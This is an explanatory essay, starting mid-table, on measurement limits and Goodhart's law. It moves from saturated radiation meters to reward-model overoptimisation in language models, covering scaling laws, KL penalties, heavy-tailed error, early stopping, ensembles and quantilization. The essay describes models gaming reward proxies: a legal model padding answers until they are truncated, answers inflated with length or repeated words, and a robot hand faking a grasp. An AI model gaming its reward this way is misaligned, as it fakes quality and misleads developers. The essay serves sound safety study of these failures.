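| Chernobyl, 1986 | 3.6 roentgens per hour (about 0.03 Gy/h) | Off the scale | Several Gy/h on the site |
| Goiânia, 1987 | 0.00003 Gy/h | Full scale | 4.56 Gy/h at 1 m from the whole, unshielded source |
| Fukushima, 2013 | 100 mSv/h | 100 mSv/h | 1,800 mSv/h nine days later |

The 18-fold increase in the headline compares a measurement with the top of an instrument's scale. If the true level on the first day was already 1,700 mSv/h, the increase was only 6 per cent. TEPCO's *Explanation regarding the high radiation levels (maximum 1,800 mSv/h) found at tanks* (2013) states that nearly all of the 1,800 mSv/h was beta radiation, which travels only a short distance, and that the level fell from 1,800 mSv/h at 5 cm above the floor to 15 mSv/h at 50 cm. News reports that four hours there would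 be fatal had treated the 1,800 figure as a dose to the whole body.

### Alarms, second instruments and lower bounds

An overload alarm is more reliable if it monitors a quantity that keeps rising when the count rate no longer does. Eberline's warning depended on the count rate, so it failed when the count rate did. The manufacturer Ludlum Measurements describes a circuit that instead monitors the electric current through the detector. In a very strong field, the pulses become too small to count and the meter appears not to be working, but the current continues to increase. Once the current passes a set value, the circuit sends the needle to full scale. For a Geiger tube, a technician should set the circuit to trigger above the top of the meter's scale but before the reading stops rising. The circuit needs adjusting again if the detector is replaced with another type.

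A reading at the top of the scale is a lower bound on the true value. The Fukushima workers should have recorded their first result as "at least 100", which would not have supported a claim of an 18-fold rise. The physicist in Goiânia had good evidence of more than 30 micrograys per hour, unless his meter was faulty. His second meter ruled out a fault but could not measure the strongest fields, and the authorities later turned to a hospital physicist who had instruments with a wider range. Treating the limit as a lower bound does not help with a reversed reading, since 337 counts per second is far from the top of the scale. Only an overload alarm or a different kind of instrument would reveal the error.

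Having two instruments helps little if people trust the wrong one. In 1990, an operator at a plant in Soreq, Israel, which used radioactive cobalt to sterilise medical products, saw a light indicating that the source was safely in storage, while a radiation alarm indicated that it was not. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Soreq*, he trusted the light, partly because the alarm had gone off falsely about three years before. He disconnected the alarm and went in with a portable meter that did not respond on its low range because of a broken connection. He had not tested the meter on the small radioactive source kept at the door for that purpose, and there was a spare in a nearby room. He received a dose of 10 to 20 grays and died 36 days later.

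The operator should have acted on the reading that indicated more danger until someone had explained why the instruments disagreed, because believing a false alarm would only have delayed him. None of these instruments was saturated, but the right response would have been the same if one had been.

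## Reward models for language models

When developers train a language model to answer questions, the goal G is an answer that people would judge to be good. Asking people to judge every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers use a proxy M, the score that a second model, called a reward model, gives to the answer. Selecting for higher scores improves the answers at first, but if developers select too strongly, the answers get worse while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. They can vary the selection pressure and record the whole curve of answer quality, which they can't do for height or star players.

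### How a reward model works

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual procedure. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train the reward model to give each answer a number r, so that the differences between the numbers predict people's choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

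If two answers' scores differ by 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88 per cent. Only differences matter, so researchers can set the average score of ordinary answers to 0.

Developers use the scores in two common ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model in many small steps so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

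Either method moves the answers away from what the model would ordinarily write. KL divergence measures how far. It is the average, over the new answers, of the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which is called a KL penalty.

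### The measured curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the curve carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score counted as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

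The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the average gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.)

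Gao and colleagues show their constants only in graphs, so the table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at about n = 147. The best of 60,000 is worse than the best of 10, but still better than an ordinary answer. The gain would not disappear until n reached about 24 million.

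For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1.01, almost the same height as in the table, but at a KL divergence of 16.4 instead of 4. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence, both to improve answers and to make them worse. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The formula for reinforcement learning also has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes.

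Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the turning point depends more on the reward model than on the model it scores, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

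### Is this a change in regime?

Gao and colleagues think the extremal mechanism is mainly responsible for the fall. If the longer answer is always the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons, so long that extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. More comparisons of the old, shorter answers would not show that length stops helping, so by the test in the first section this is a change in regime.

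The average curve looks more predictable than that. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. In the made-up example, the gain at n = 10 is already 30 per cent below the straight line R = d, so accurate gold scores for mild selection would be enough to estimate β and locate the peak. In the bounded normal example, by contrast, the limit had almost no effect until shortly before the turn.

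Both descriptions can be right because they concern different data. The turn doesn't show in the comparisons used to train the reward model, but it does show in gold scores for mildly optimised answers. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating further, partly because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The formulas could stop working if a more capable model did so.

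### The judge is also a model

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows the difference between a gold model and a person. A small reward model with 12 million parameters chose the answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers compared (n) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
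| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, which was the best-of-10 answer, but the gold model scored the pothole slightly higher. A person would probably have seen a steeper decline than the gold scores indicate. The table also shows that scores for a single question are irregular. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

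The gold model and the proxies also share a basic design, so they may make some of the same mistakes. An answer that exploits a shared mistake scores well on both, so the experiment doesn't detect the harm. People can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They used a different judge, GPT-4, which is also a model with its own preferences, and measured quality by how often it preferred the trained model's answers to those in the data set. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well too, but a parabola in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data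 do not show which shape is right.

Developers often notice the problem through other tests. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes training runs that seem to be going well because the reward keeps rising, while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are answers that are long and confident but no more helpful, and rare words repeated because the reward model happens to score them highly.

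### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far to optimise with a given amount of preference data. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons (not the proxy, as elsewhere) and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the developer allows.

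In their model, each possible answer has a gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new question. The developer has no information about the rest, so the best possible choice is the best of those 2pM. The average of the best of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The KL budget sets a separate limit of σ√(2K), however good the reward model is. Together these give

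gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

They also construct a case that comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when both budgets are large. The table uses σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The limit stops rising once the KL budget reaches log(1 + 2pM), and the last column gives the number of answers at which best-of-n sampling uses that much KL divergence.

| Comparisons M | log(1 + 2pM) | Upper limit on gain | Answers compared (n) |
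|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 34 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 330 |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 3,300 |
| 600,000 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 33,000 |

Ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many answers, but each further tenfold increase adds less gain. In the constructed case, the useful number of answers, n, grows only with the square root of the number of comparisons, M. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the rule indicates how the KL budget should grow as data accumulate, but not its starting value.

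The law also describes gold reward levelling off rather than falling. In the proof, each answer's proxy score is its average gold reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy score is always correct and a larger KL budget never lowers expected gold reward. Real reward models are less well calibrated, and the size of the decline past the peak depends on their errors, which the theory leaves out.

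Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new questions, with up to 8,192 answers per question, and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

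That rules out rapid growth with more data, but a curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent. The log M and √(log M) curves are hard to tell apart because log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 over the range Aouad and colleagues tested, and a square root is nearly straight over so short a range. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest reward model slightly better. With no noise in the labels, √(log M) fitted the larger reward models better.

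They also kept the number of comparisons per question at 300, so 600 comparisons covered only two questions and 300,000 covered 1,000. Some of the improvement could come from the wider range of questions rather than the larger number of comparisons. They approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, but never trained a language model with it. They leave tests with actual reinforcement learning and human preferences to future work.

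### A legal model that ran out of room

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) found a decline at a much smaller KL divergence. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded only the number of citations and legal terms and the length of the answer. They measured success by checking the model's answers against an answer key, not by having another model score them.

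| Training step | Reported KL divergence | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | 28 |

The drop from 42 to 28 is only about 2.2 standard errors, and it comes from a single training run. Accuracy also never rises in these figures, so they lack the initial improvement that defines a turning point. The KL values may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues' either, because training software often reports KL as an average per token (a token is a word or part of one). If these values are per-token averages, 0.00725 over an answer of about 136 tokens comes to roughly 1 nat, similar to the KL of best-of-6 sampling.

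By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50 to 7 per cent. Most of this drop came from answers being cut off before they reached a yes or no, rather than from worse legal reasoning. Answers could not exceed 256 tokens, and the model was instructed to put its yes or no at the end. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit. As the model wrote longer answers, the limit cut most of them off, and the share with a readable yes or no fell from 90 to 11 per cent.

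Past that point, extra words replace the answer, just as extra steps eventually replace sleep. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and a test with a higher limit could settle whether it did. They suggest asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length. Comparing the 308 words with the 256 tokens could have revealed the problem before training.

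### How a boundary turns the path

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why a limit can cause a reversal. The paper describes each behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, all possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides. The true reward and the proxy reward each rise steadily in some direction within this solid, and training moves the behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

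Suppose a cleaning robot can work up to 4 hours a day, with x hours spent washing and y hours vacuuming. The goal is 2x + y, but the proxy counts only y. The robot starts with x = 2 and y = 0.

| | Washing x | Vacuuming y (proxy) | Goal 2x + y | Goal x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Time runs out | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

As in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the goal falls once the resources run out, because each extra hour of vacuuming then takes an hour away from washing. This is a change in regime with a sharp corner. In the last column, the robot and the limit are the same, but the goal is closer to the proxy and never falls.

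Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small artificial problems, such as finding a way across a grid, and saw this reversal in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases with different problems, rewards and amounts of optimisation. That figure depends on the problems they chose, none of which involved language models, but it shows that an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a reversal.

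### Heavy-tailed error

A reversal can also happen without any boundary, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose the goal follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is the goal plus an independent error. A high proxy value could consist entirely of error, or of 2 units from the goal and the rest from error. The table shows how many times more likely the smaller error in the second case is than the larger error in the first, for three kinds of error.

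| Error distribution | Proxy of 5 | Proxy of 20 | Proxy of 100 | Expected goal as the proxy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | over 10⁸⁵ | Keeps rising, at half the proxy |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | Levels off at 1 |
| Heavy-tailed, density proportional to 1/x³ | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.06 | Returns towards 0, the average |

With normal error, very large errors are so rare that a good part of a high proxy value must come from the goal. With heavy-tailed error, an error of 98 is hardly more likely than one of 100, so a proxy value of 100 gives almost no information about the goal. The options with the most extreme proxy values are then no better than average. The steady and volatile people in the section on skill produced a similar curve, because their combined luck has more extreme values than a normal distribution.

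*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the distribution of reward error affects training with a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the best policy (the trained model's way of answering) arbitrarily good. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an extremely high proxy reward but are no better than the original model.

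Suppose a reward model's error exceeds x with probability 1/x². An error above a million then occurs once in a trillion ordinary answers. A model that produces such an answer once in 1,000 times raises its average proxy reward by at least 1,000, at a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. The other 999 answers are unchanged, and the one with the huge error is no better than average. If the error were instead exponential with mean 1, raising its average by 1,000 would take about 990 nats, so a KL penalty would prevent it.

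Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed error, though they caution that future sources of reward may differ. Their results make independent heavy-tailed error an unlikely explanation for the falls in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Independent normal error is also unlikely, because the gold score would then have kept rising. The error probably depended on the kind of answer, which fits the explanation based on length.

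Majka and El-Mhamdi show how much it matters whether the error depends on the goal. In the simplest version of their example, the goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The error is 1 plus an exponential amount whose mean is 1/G, so poor options tend to have large errors. Solving for the expected goal gives:

| Proxy | Expected goal | Share of options above this proxy |
|---|---|---|
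| 2 | 0.62 | 91% |
| 3 | 1.14 | 62% |
| 5 | 1.59 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 5% |

The same rule connects the goal and the error throughout, yet the expected goal rises and then falls almost to its minimum. Even mild selection can cause problems, since the best of 10 options has a 94 per cent chance of being above 5. In other versions of the example, a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster. The heaviness of the tails is therefore not enough to judge whether a proxy is safe.

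### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest safeguard is to stop optimising before the goal starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that does not require measuring the goal. The developer needs an upper limit on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the goal rise fastest. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below its maximum possible value times the sine of that limit.

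For the cleaning robot, the proxy rises by 1 per unit of movement until time runs out and by 0.71 afterwards. The angle between the proxy and the goal 2x + y is 63 degrees, whose sine is 0.89, so the rule correctly stops the robot at the corner. For the goal x + 2y, the angle is 27 degrees and the sine is 0.45, so the rule correctly lets the robot continue. If the developer knew only that the angle was at most 63 degrees, the rule would stop the robot in both cases, losing a quarter of the achievable goal when the goal is x + 2y.

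In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. It can also fail if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed. Estimating that angle for a large language model would require some good measurements of the goal.

For best-of-n sampling, a roughly right value of n may be good enough. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that any d between half and one and a half times the best distance keeps at least three-quarters of the maximum gain. In the made-up example, that range covers every n from 7 to about 22,000, because KL divergence grows slowly with n. People could rate answers at a few widely spaced values of n and choose the n with the best ratings.

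*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a fixed limit on optimisation. The first claim is true if nobody measures the goal, because the proxy keeps rising past that point. But Gao and colleagues predicted gold scores at stronger selection from scores at weaker selection. The argument applies better to systems much more capable than any tested so far, or to cases where the first failure would be too serious to learn from.

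KL penalties do not seem to improve much on early stopping. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings. A penalty is still convenient because the model settles at some distance from its starting point by itself, so nobody has to choose when to stop training.

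Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly, because the new reward model is trained on the kind of answers the language model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculate that if k rounds of this divide the total distance d equally, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The gold score's peak would then be k times as far away and k times as high. No real training run could improve in that way indefinitely, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

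### Ensembles and quantilization

An ensemble is a group of reward models. A developer can use their average score or, more cautiously, the lowest one, so that an answer has to satisfy them all. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each have an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.45. If half the variance is common to all five, averaging reduces it only to 0.77, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71. Models trained on the same comparisons may share errors of this kind, such as all learning that longer answers are better.

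Published conclusions are consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues cite two papers on ensembles. The title of Coste and colleagues' paper says that ensembles help mitigate overoptimisation, and the title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper adds that they do not eliminate reward hacking.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the top-scoring share of a model's ordinary answers instead of taking the one with the highest proxy score. If the share is a tenth, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as it was before. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful but gets the highest proxy score, quantilization chooses it one time in 1,000, whereas always taking the top-scoring answer would choose it every time.

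| Method | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the top tenth | 0.1% |
| Best of 26 | 0.26% |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% |

Choosing from the top tenth has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats, the same as taking the best of 26, but is less than half as likely to produce the harmful answer. The drawback is a smaller gain when the proxy is accurate. If the proxy and the goal were identical and normally distributed, the top tenth would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.98 for the best of 26.

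This calculation is the main argument for quantilization, since neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested the method. Quantilization protects against harmful answers only if they are rare among ordinary ones. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the top tenth of options are those with a proxy value above 10. Their average goal value is about 0.12, compared with 1 for a random choice from all options.
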